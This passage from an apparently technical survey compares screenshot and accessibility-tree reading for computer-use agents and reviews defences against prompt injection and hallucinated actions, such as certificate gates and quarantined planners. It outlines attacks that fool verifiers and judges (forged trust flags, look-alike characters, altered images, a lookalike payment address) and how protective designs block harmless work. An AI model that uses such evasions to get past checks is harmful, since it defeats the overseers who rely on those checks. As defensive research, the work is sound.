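| Chrome | 11 | 8 | 17 |
| VLC (video player) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| VS Code (code editor) | 9 | 13 | 16 |
| Thunderbird (email) | 14 | 20 | 8 |
| LibreOffice Impress | 32 | 50 | 50 |
| LibreOffice Writer | 21 | 50 | 16 |
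| LibreOffice Calc | 14 | 50 | 10 |

Adding the tree increased the number of steps in five applications and reduced it in three. All three LibreOffice tasks reached the limit of 50 steps, so the agent may not have finished them. The largest reduction was in GIMP, perhaps because the tree lists an image editor's menus and tools, though it can't represent the picture. Each application had only one task, so different tasks could have reversed any of these results.

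Extra steps are expensive because many agents send the model their whole history each time. If every step adds k tokens to the prompt, a run of n steps processes

k + 2k + … + nk = k·n(n + 1)/2

tokens in total. On the GIMP task, 49 steps would come to 1,225k and 17 steps to 153k. Each observation could therefore be eight times as long with the tree, and the total would be the same. On the Writer task, going from 21 steps to 50 would raise the total from 231k to 1,275k, even before counting the tokens in the tree itself. An agent that keeps only its last few observations avoids this growth, and its total rises roughly in line with the number of steps.

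Building the tree took between 3 and 26 seconds, depending on how many elements the window contained. Rebuilding it at every step would add between one and nearly nine minutes to a 20-step run. Browsers seem to be much faster. In the shopping study, GPT-4.1 averaged 92 seconds and around 23 steps per browsing task, or about four seconds per step, including the model's reply.

Capturing a screenshot took under 2% of Agent S2's time. Planning took 53%, and reviewing the result of each action took another 34%. A faster capture method would therefore save little time unless it also shortened the prompts or reduced the number of steps.

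Agents that rely on screenshots also lose time to missed clicks. Abhyankar and colleagues also studied GTA1, an agent that uses only screenshots. In 23% of its failures, the planning model repeatedly chose the right action, but a separate grounding model kept returning the wrong coordinates. In one run, the agent spent 18 steps trying to open a list of search engines in Chrome's settings, which took 27 minutes and cost $8.47. If the list had been in the accessibility tree, using an element reference would have avoided the problem.

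### How far screenshots alone now go

When OSWorld was released in 2024, the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks and people completed 72.36%, according to the *OSWorld* page maintained by the benchmark's developers at XLANG Lab. Models struggled mainly with grounding and knowing how the software worked. Structured input was an obvious remedy for poor grounding.

Old scores do not show how much reading screenshots helped. In the results that Abhyankar and colleagues collected, GPT-4 scored highest among the agents that read only the accessibility tree, at 11.7%. The screenshot agents in the same table scored between 24% and 41%, but they used newer models and could take 50 or 100 steps instead of 15.

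XLANG Lab corrected many of the tasks in July 2025 and called the new version OSWorld-Verified. Yutori, which develops its own agents, reproduces the lab's verified results as of 7 August 2026 in its *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

| Date of result | System | Extra channels besides the screen | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | None | 35.8% |
| August 2025 | AutoGLM-OS-9B | Accessibility tree and code | 47.3% |
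| September 2025 | AutoGLM-OS-9B, later version | Code | 48.0% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 72.1% |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Code | 90.2% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | None | 86.0% |

AutoGLM-OS-9B is the only system scoring above 35% that used an accessibility tree, and its next version did slightly better without one. The two versions may differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the tree's effect. Still, these results suggest that developers at the top of this leaderboard no longer think they need the tree.

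The 90.2% system had the advantage of running code. Printing a spreadsheet cell with a command is also a way to read it. A model chooses the command, but the program that runs it is usually deterministic, so fixed code may still contribute to the highest score in a different form. The gap between 86.0% and 90.2% could also be partly chance, because each figure comes from a single run of about 360 tasks.

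These scores also overstate how well agents use a screen. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, and that scripts could replace much of the clicking in another 30%. Even an agent that works only from screenshots can open a terminal window and type commands. Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks.

Better grounding probably explains much of the improvement. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests how well models locate controls in detailed screenshots of professional software, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports scores of 92.7% for the new model and 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Vardanyan saw vision models miss small calendar cells in 2025, but those models were several generations older.

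APIs may still help a screenshot agent. The OSWorld-MCP benchmark (2025) gives agents API functions as well as the screen, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 35.3% of its tasks within 15 steps. On OSWorld-Verified, the same model completed 31.2% within 15 steps from screenshots alone. The tasks and settings may not match exactly, so the four-point difference is only a rough guide.

### Tasks that take people more than an hour

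*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim using receipts from an email account, charges from a bank website and personal details from an old report. Every model in the June paper worked from screenshots.

Claude Opus 4.8 did best, fully completing 20.6% of the tasks. Its partial score, which reflects the share of each task's checkpoints that an agent passes, was 54.8%. It cost about $72 per task, or about $350 per fully completed task. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% at about $26 per task, or almost $200 per completed task.

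Scores have risen quickly since then. Snorkel AI, which helped develop *OSWorld 2.0*, now ranks Claude Opus 5 first on its leaderboard for the benchmark, with 44.3% of tasks fully completed and a partial score of 77.7%. But the leaderboard also lists the same model with the same reasoning effort and tools at 31.4% and 68.3%, without an explanation for the difference.

Other recent results are hard to compare with these. OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but only on the tasks that work without internet access. Steel.dev, a site that tracks agent benchmarks, lists a partial score of 77.9% and a completion rate of 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but Anthropic modified some of the tasks and the grading for that run.

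The benchmark provides little evidence about which way of reading is better, because it has no results with accessibility trees. The paper attributes most failures to agents forgetting constraints, missing messages that arrived during the task, guessing when they should have asked the user, or skipping a final check. Reading the screen more accurately would not fix most of these.

Agents can save time by acting several times after each look at the screen. Claude Opus 4.8 made 482 tool calls per task in 103 steps, or almost five per step. This makes an audit harder, because the auditor has only one saved screenshot for several actions, and the screen may have changed before the last of them.

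Newer models also finish sooner. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Where each kind of reading is available

Someone has to build and maintain an API. In the shopping study, browsing required nothing extra from the shops, while MCP and NLWeb each required a new interface. The RAG agent needed a crawler to copy the pages, and crawling may fail if a site blocks it or loads its content by script. Accessibility trees come with most software, but their quality depends on labels that many developers leave out, as WebAIM's surveys show.

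*OS-Omni* relies on screenshots because they are available on every platform, but its success rates show that agents still can't use every platform equally well.

| Platform | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| Web | 76.9% | 70.8% | 81.3% |
| Windows | 78.4% | 62.5% | 58.3% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% | 39.6% |
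| iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% | 18.8% |

People did about equally well on every platform, but both models did far better on Linux than on iOS. High scores on OSWorld, which runs mostly on Linux, are therefore weak evidence of how well agents do on phones. Adding structure doubled two models' success rates on the iPhone tasks in *iOSWorld*, so structure may also help more where screenshot agents are weak.

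For some tasks, the structure does not contain the answer. Suppose Northfield publishes a chart of paper prices as an image. The DOM holds the image's address and perhaps a short description, but none of the prices. If a script instead draws the chart from a table in the page's code, an extractor can return the exact prices, while a model looking at the chart would have to estimate them from the bars' heights.

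Drawings and layouts cause similar problems. In *OSWorld 2.0*, 45 of the 108 tasks, such as rebuilding a part in the design program FreeCAD, require visual or spatial precision, and 30 involve editing images, video, audio or 3D models. Most of the WebGames tasks that FillApp failed also needed fine visual judgement.

Code can still be useful in visual work. GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, APIs and files, compared with 37% for Claude Opus 4.7, but its partial score on tasks that need visual or spatial precision was higher, at 51.2% against 43.9%. This may be because design programs store exact measurements in files that a script can read or change. Relying on code, APIs and files hurt GPT-5.5 when a requirement appeared only on the screen.

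### The price of one order

Suppose a company wants an agent to order paper from Northfield's online shop. The closest published figures are for the 15 tasks in the shopping study that involved filling a cart or checking out. The study gives GPT-5's total tokens and cost for each interface. Since GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the number of output tokens must be about

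(cost − 0.00000125 × total tokens) / 0.00000875.

For browsing, GPT-5 used 182,320 tokens at a cost of $0.35, which gives about 14,000 output tokens and 168,000 input tokens.

GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 at the same prices. The table applies these prices to GPT-5's token counts.

| Interface | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost with GPT-5 | Cost at the newer prices | Tasks completed | Time with GPT-5 |
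|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing | 168,000 | 14,000 | $0.35 | $2.38 | 10 of 15 | 395 seconds |
| MCP | 189,000 | 4,400 | $0.28 | $2.11 | 14 of 15 | 88 seconds |
| NLWeb | 79,000 | 4,100 | $0.14 | $1.00 | 14 of 15 | 50 seconds |
| RAG | 17,000 | 1,900 | $0.04 | $0.26 | 14 of 15 | 35 seconds |

Failed attempts widen the gap. If the company notices and retries each failure, a completed order would cost about $3.55 by browsing and $1.08 through NLWeb. The completion rates come from only 15 tasks, though, and GPT-4.1 completed all 15 by browsing. A newer model would probably also use a different number of tokens. The study didn't use prompt caching, which lets a provider charge less for text it has already processed. Caching would probably save the most on browsing, where the agent resends much of the text at every step.

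The study includes no screenshot agent, so the following comparison is rough. Suppose a screenshot agent took 23 steps, the browsing agent's average, and the model received the current screenshot and up to three earlier ones at each step, as in *OS-Omni*. The model would process 86 images in total. If each image and its accompanying text took about 2,800 tokens, the total would match the browsing agent's average of 241,136 tokens per task. If they took fewer, screenshots would use fewer tokens than the accessibility tree.

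Whether an API is worth building depends on who pays for it. At the newer prices, NLWeb saves $1.38 per order compared with browsing. If Northfield spent $5,000 building the API, the savings would match that cost after about 3,600 orders, but they would go to Northfield's customers.

For payments, accuracy matters more than any of these costs. If one way of reading sent one more payment in a thousand to the wrong account, the expected loss on a £4,310 invoice would rise by £4.31, more than the whole cost of any order in the table.

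## Designs that check a model's reading against extracted evidence

When a model misreads Northfield's account number, the correct digits are often available elsewhere, for example in the page structure. Three designs from 2026 reduce how much an agent depends on the model's reading. Tactile gives the model the most structured evidence it can find for each target on the screen. Evidence-carrying agents let the model propose an action, but run it only if separate programs confirm the facts the action relies on. Prudentia, an agent from Microsoft researchers, hides untrusted text from the model that plans the work.

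### Tactile: accessibility data first, pixels last

Tactile sits between an existing agent and the desktop. When the agent requests the state of an application, Tactile first reads the accessibility tree. If a control has no useful name there, Tactile can add lines of text from OCR. Where neither helps, as with the timeline of a video editor, the agent uses the screenshot.

Tactile uses fixed code to convert all positions to one coordinate system, merge evidence about the same target and rank the results. The model receives a short list of targets, each with its role or text, state, position, supported actions and evidence source. If an OCR line reading "Download invoice" overlaps a button in the accessibility tree, Tactile can combine them into one target labeled with both sources.

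The source also affects how Tactile acts. When a button is in the tree, Tactile can press it through the operating system, without simulating a mouse click. When it has only an OCR line, it clicks the centre of the text. After acting, it reads the application again and records whether anything confirms that the action worked. OCR and the screenshot fallback rely on trained models, and a language model chooses the target, so only part of this process is deterministic.

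Liu and colleagues tested Tactile with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on macOS tasks with a limit of 100 steps. The share of tasks completed rose from 41.1% to 50.0% overall, from 45.2% to 55.3% where applications had good accessibility data, and from 27.8% to 33.3% where they did not.

The study gives no uncertainty estimates, but its percentages are consistent with 62 of 151 tasks completed without Tactile and 75 of 150 with it. If the two sets of runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −2 to +20 percentage points. Using the same tasks in both sets probably narrows that range. Still, the gain on applications with poor accessibility data seems to come from completing two more tasks out of 36.

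The researchers also compared four agents on 96 tasks. Codex improved from 38.5% without Tactile to 50.0%, Claude Code from 33.3% to 43.8%, OpenCode from 33.3% to 40.6% and Goose from 41.7% to 43.8%. The second score in each pair is an upper bound, because it counts a task as a success if the agent succeeded in any of three settings, one without Tactile and two with it. This combined score can't be lower than the score without Tactile, and luck alone can raise it. An agent that succeeded at random a third of the time in each setting would have a combined score of 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%.

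Tactile's logs can help explain a failure by showing whether the right target was missing, filtered out or ranked too low, or whether it was chosen correctly but the action was badly executed. However, nothing in the design stops the model from typing 80381945 into the account field when the evidence it was given contains 60381945.

### Certificates for the facts behind an action

In *Hallucination as Exploit*, Zhang and colleagues describe a design that can stop such an action. For each kind of action, a schema lists the facts, called predicates, that must be true. A click, for instance, requires an element with the stated label at the stated position, a match with the user's task and a safe source. A schema for paying Northfield might require that the invoice lists this account for payment, that the amount matches, and that the invoice comes from Northfield's own site.

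The model first proposes the action, and the schema turns it into a list of predicates. Separate programs called verifiers then read the DOM, the OCR text and the accessibility tree, and issue a certificate for each fact they can confirm. A certificate has eight fields. One for the account number might look like this:

```
type         document field
value        60381945
region       element e6
source       invoice page 1182
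verifier     DOM parser 2.3
confidence   0.99
time         1 December 2026, 09:12:07
trust label  trusted observation
```

A piece of fixed code, the gate, compares the certificates with the schema and returns one of three outcomes:

- *Allow*, if certificates with enough confidence and a suitable trust label cover every predicate.
- *Ask*, if the evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible.
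- *Block*, if the evidence contradicts the action or a required source is missing.

If the model proposed paying 80381945, the certificate above would contradict it and the gate would block the payment. The model's own statements never count as evidence. *VeriCUA* (2026), a design for checking agent runs, similarly classifies accessibility data and saved files as "attested", but the agent's claims only as "asserted".

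The gate is deterministic, unlike the consistency gate described earlier, where a model judges whether a crop shows the target. The DOM and accessibility parsers are also fixed code, but the OCR verifier, Tesseract, can misread a smudged digit. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a human confirm financial transfers even with the gate in place.

### The error bound and one supplier payment

The gate can still allow an action that rests on an unsupported claim, meaning one that is false, has no evidence behind it or comes only from untrusted content. This can happen if the schema omits a fact that matters, if a bug lets an action bypass the gate, or if a verifier confirms something it should not. Zhang and colleagues put an upper limit on the probability:

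Pr(wrongly allowed) ≤ δ_schema + δ_impl + Σ εₚ, summed over the unsupported predicates p.

Here δ_schema is the probability that the schema omits an important predicate, δ_impl is the probability of a bypass, and εₚ is the probability that the verifiers wrongly confirm predicate p. The limit is a sum because the probability that at least one of these failures happens is never more than their individual probabilities added together, whether or not the failures are independent.

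Suppose the schema gap for the Northfield payment is 0.01, the implementation gap is 0.001, and the model has made three unsupported claims, each with a verifier error of 0.002. These figures are invented, but they give

0.01 + 0.001 + 3 × 0.002 = 0.017.

At most 17 in 1,000 payments where the model's claims are unsupported would go through. If 1% of all payments had unsupported claims, at most 17 in 100,000 of all payments would have unsupported claims and still go through.

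The sum is also a looser limit than necessary. The gate requires a certificate for every predicate, so all three false claims would have to pass. The chance of that can't exceed the smallest of the three error rates, 0.002, which lowers the limit to 0.013. Under either limit, the schema gap contributes more than the verifiers do, so a company with these figures would gain more by checking its list of required facts than by buying better OCR.

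### Results with real certificates and with perfect ones

The next table starts with the tests that had to extract real evidence and ends with those that assumed it.

| Test | Certificates | Unsafe actions allowed | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the verifiers, after fixes | Extracted from hostile content | 0 of 1,700 | – |
| End-to-end tasks | Extracted from DOM, OCR and accessibility data | 0 of 140 | 60 of 60 |
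| Browser tasks | Extracted from live pages | 0 of 85 | 30 of 35 |
| Replayed tasks, GPT-5.4 | Assumed perfect | 0 of 4,805 | 2,683 of 2,683 |
| Replayed tasks, three other models | Assumed perfect | 0% | 100% |

The end-to-end and browser tests are the best evidence. Zero failures in 140 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.7%, and zero in 85 with up to 4.3%. In the browser test, the gate allowed 85.7% of the harmless actions and sent the other five to the user because it could not verify the address the agent was trying to open. The researchers wrote all of these tasks, so attacks on a real company could take forms the tests did not cover.

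The replay of 7,488 tasks is the largest test but provides the least evidence about safety in use, because a gate that refuses every uncertified action must score zero when the certificates are perfect, unless its code has a bug.

Half of the unsafe end-to-end tasks were false-belief attacks. These contain no instruction but mislead the agent about a fact, such as whether a page belongs to the user's bank. The gate let through 40% of these attacks when it consulted only one verifier and none when it consulted all of them. The appendix cited for the 40% figure does not contain it.

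When GPT-5.4 replaced the gate as a safety judge, it allowed 99% of the unsafe actions. Giving it the list of predicates reduced this to 91%, and a vote among five answers gave 88%. The best version, which had to reconsider each case, still allowed 79% of the unsafe actions and approved only 71% of the harmless ones.

A judge modelled on Progent, a system for restricting agents' privileges, did much better. It stopped all 40 ordinary unsafe actions but allowed 7 of 30 designed to mislead it. In one type of attack, the user asked to pay a bill at a plausible but untrusted web address, and the judge allowed the payment on the grounds that the user had requested it. The gate blocked the payment because the address was not on its list of trusted domains.

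That list gave the gate an advantage. The two judge prompts printed in the paper contain nothing like it, so the comparison doesn't show how a judge with the same information would perform. The gate would also block a genuine bill from a new supplier until someone added the supplier's domain.

### How much of the error becomes measurable

The advantage of certificates is that each one concerns one fact and comes from one program. When a payment goes wrong, an auditor can find the false certificate and rerun the verifier on the saved page. Zhang and colleagues argue instead that certificates turn hidden model error into measurable verifier error, but model error is not entirely hidden, since Jin and colleagues measured how often models extract the wrong value from invoices.

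The measured rates depend heavily on the input. Zhang and colleagues attacked their own verifiers in 17 ways, with 100 attempts each. After the fixes, four of the five attacks on the accessibility verifier still succeeded every time, while the DOM and OCR attacks never succeeded. An average error rate, such as the 0.002 in the payment example, would describe neither case well, because an attacker can choose the input on which the verifier fails.

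The gate blocked the accessibility attacks because other verifiers disagreed. For facts about a source, the gate requires at least one verifier to report the source as trusted and none to report it as untrusted. If two verifiers each err 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both will err 0.25% of the time. An attacker who controls both kinds of evidence removes that independence. When the researchers combined a false trust flag in the accessibility data with look-alike characters in the image, and switched off the relevant fixes, all 100 attacks passed.

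In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found similar weaknesses in a different system. Comparing a model's reading of the screenshot with the DOM caught one kind of disguised advertisement but missed another. They then asked a second model to confirm the first model's reading, but an altered image defeated that check even when it was set so strictly that it often rejected harmless actions. Two verifiers are therefore a weak safeguard if the same attacker supplies everything they read.

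Verifiers can also agree on an accidental error, such as a digit changed by a faulty scanner. Their measured error rates would not include this failure, because each verifier would have read the scan correctly.

The parser also depends on a page's metadata, such as the fields that record where its text came from. In a stress test, none of 493 changes to the content itself, such as look-alike letters and invisible characters, got a false certificate past the gate, but removing or renaming metadata fields did in 428 of 600 attempts. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker would need to compromise the system that supplies those fields, so someone who can only edit a web page probably could not do this.

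The schema gap may be the hardest to measure. When GPT-5.4 wrote schemas for 12 new tools, it found 46% of the 50 predicates that experts had listed. More lenient matching raised this to 88%. After further attacks exposed some omissions and an expert spent less than a minute per tool reviewing the rest, the schemas covered all 50. But the test scored the schemas against the experts' list, so it could not reveal a fact that the experts had overlooked.

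The paper treats the missing 54% as the schema gap. On that assumption, using the unrepaired schemas in the payment example would raise the limit from 0.017 to about 0.547. Even one omission can matter. A schema that required only that the account number appear on Northfield's page would not stop a payment to a number that a criminal had put there. The claim that hidden error becomes measurable therefore holds only for the facts that someone listed and the failures that someone tested.

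### Text that the planning model never reads

A certificate can confirm an account number, but it doesn't stop the model from reading a hostile sentence beside that number. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, which builds on FIDES. FIDES and CaMeL, two systems from 2025, divide the work between two models. A planning model chooses which tools to call and doesn't normally read untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that can't call tools.

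Suppose Prudentia has to pay Northfield. The planner calls a tool to fetch the invoice, and fixed code labels the text as untrusted and stores it in a variable. The planner receives only the variable's name, such as `#invoice-1#`. It then calls the quarantined model to find the account number, and the code puts the answer in a second variable. The planner proposes a payment with the second variable's name in the account field.

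Before filling in the account number, the code would check the number's label. Anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted, so under a policy that requires a trusted account number, a person would have to approve the payment. A hostile sentence in the invoice could affect the quarantined model's answer, but it could not make the planner call a different tool.

Some tasks can't work this way, because the next step depends on what the text says. CaMeL does not allow the plan to depend on such text. FIDES and Prudentia let the planner read a variable's contents, but from then on the code treats everything the planner does as influenced by untrusted data, and a person has to approve each consequential action.

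Prudentia's planner also receives the rules, so it can postpone opening a variable or ask the user to endorse the text. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals.

Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark with hostile posts on copies of GitLab and Reddit. Attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of runs, depending on the model and site, and never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent. With o3-mini on Reddit, for example, it completed 58.3% of tasks, compared with 25.0% for the ordinary agent, apparently because its planner no longer saw the distracting instructions. The tasks were unusually favourable to Prudentia, though, because the agent only had to comment or vote and never needed to read the untrusted text.

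AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, is more demanding. The next table shows the results for GPT-5.

| Agent | Completed with no human approval | Completed with unlimited approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% |

The ordinary agent scored low without approvals because it had to ask before every consequential action, while Prudentia asked only when an action broke a rule. The benefit also depended on the model. With GPT-4o and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed 61.4% of the tasks and the ordinary agent completed 72.2%. Prudentia also cost about four to ten times as much as an agent that used labels but no variables.

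Kolluri and colleagues point out that their rules cover attacks but not hallucinations. If the quarantined model misread a blurred 60381945 as 80381945, the code would handle the wrong number exactly as it would the right one. A person asked to approve the payment might notice the error, but only by comparing the number with the invoice.

### Trusted and untrusted parts of the same screen

An API returns the text of a message in its own field, so code can easily label its source, but the pixels of a screenshot carry no record of where they came from. Foerster and colleagues avoided this problem by having the planner write a complete program, with branches for many possible screens, before it saw anything. A separate vision model then read the screen and chose which branch to follow. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, but an attacker could still make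 the vision model choose the wrong branch.

Later designs let the planner see part of the screen. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) replace untrusted parts of a page with labelled boxes before the planner receives the image. The planner can ask a quarantined model about a box, but the answer must be a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. On ten test websites, agents completed about as many tasks as they did without masking, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. The researchers had labelled those sites by hand, and the security guarantee holds only if every label is correct.

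A restricted answer, like any typed field, can still be false. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) therefore adds an independent check. A component that has not seen the value on the page works out what it should be from trusted information, such as the user's contact book. Plain code then checks whether the two values match. For Northfield, the trusted information could be the account number from earlier payments.

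The agent SA-CUA by default hides everything on the screen except the controls of the browser and other programs. It reveals other parts only when rules based on the accessibility tree mark them as trusted. A language model writes those rules in advance without reading the page's text, and fixed code applies them. On 160 screens that the researchers labelled by hand, the rules never revealed untrusted free text. Nikolić and colleagues' masking method, using model-generated labels, left 37% to 44% of that text visible.

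In *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes a small program for each step. The program determines which questions the agent will ask about hidden content and how the agent may use the answers. If the task is to copy a customer's review into a description field, the review can supply the text but can't change which field it goes into. The table compares these designs with Foerster and colleagues' CaMeL-CUA.

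| Test | Design | No protection | With the design | CaMeL-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 harmless web tasks | Secure-CUA | 55.1% | 53.6% | 13.2% |
| 65 tasks with planted attacks | SA-CUA | 95.4% | 86.2% | 18.5% |
| 36 harmless OSWorld tasks | SA-CUA | 58.3% | 30.6% | 8.3% |
| 99 harmless tasks on test websites | SA-CUA | 90.9% | 50.5% | 9.1% |

The figures are shares of tasks completed. Secure-CUA's completion rate fell the least, but Choudhary and colleagues tested it only without attacks and assumed that every part of the screen already had a correct trust label. SA-CUA's rows come from one model, Qwen3.8-27B. The unprotected agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one of three runs on 46.2% of the 65 tasks with attacks, while SA-CUA never did.

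### Refused work

SA-CUA completed only about half as many of the harmless OSWorld tasks as an unprotected agent. One reason is that its rules hide a lot of harmless content, including 56% to 77% of the trusted items on the labelled screens, depending on which model wrote the rules and which screens were included. Some tasks also require a fact that no independent source can confirm. If a user asks for a laptop with a certain feature, the only evidence may be the seller's own description.

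*Flowsh* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a command shell that tracks where an agent's data came from. With no person available to approve exceptions, the shell blocked all 40 attacks. It completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but only 12 of 33 that involved untrusted data. In 18 of the 21 failures, the shell had blocked a network request or a tool call that needed approval.

Longer tasks may make this worse. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) simulated teams of five agents on tasks with 4 to 20 tool calls. As the tasks grew more complex, teams with less suitable structures lost more useful work. The tasks were randomly generated, so the simulation is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

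However, stricter protection does not always mean more refusals. *Ajar* (2026) measured how much unnecessary access several defences left open and how many of 97 harmless tasks they prevented. Two defences left almost the same amount of access open, but the share of harmless tasks they prevented differed by 37 percentage points. Some refusals therefore seem to come from design details, and developers may be able to avoid them.

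Newer models may also resist more attacks without this protection. Seip and colleagues gave ten of their hardest tasks to Claude Opus 5 with Anthropic's ordinary safeguards. It completed all ten and resisted every attack. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two of the attacks, both emails from an address that resembled a colleague's. Ten tasks are too few to show that a model is safe, since a model with a true failure rate of up to about 28% could plausibly have no failures in ten.

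Checking supplier payments against earlier ones would sometimes stop legitimate payments too. If Northfield really changed its bank, its new account number would fail the comparison just as a fraudulent one would.
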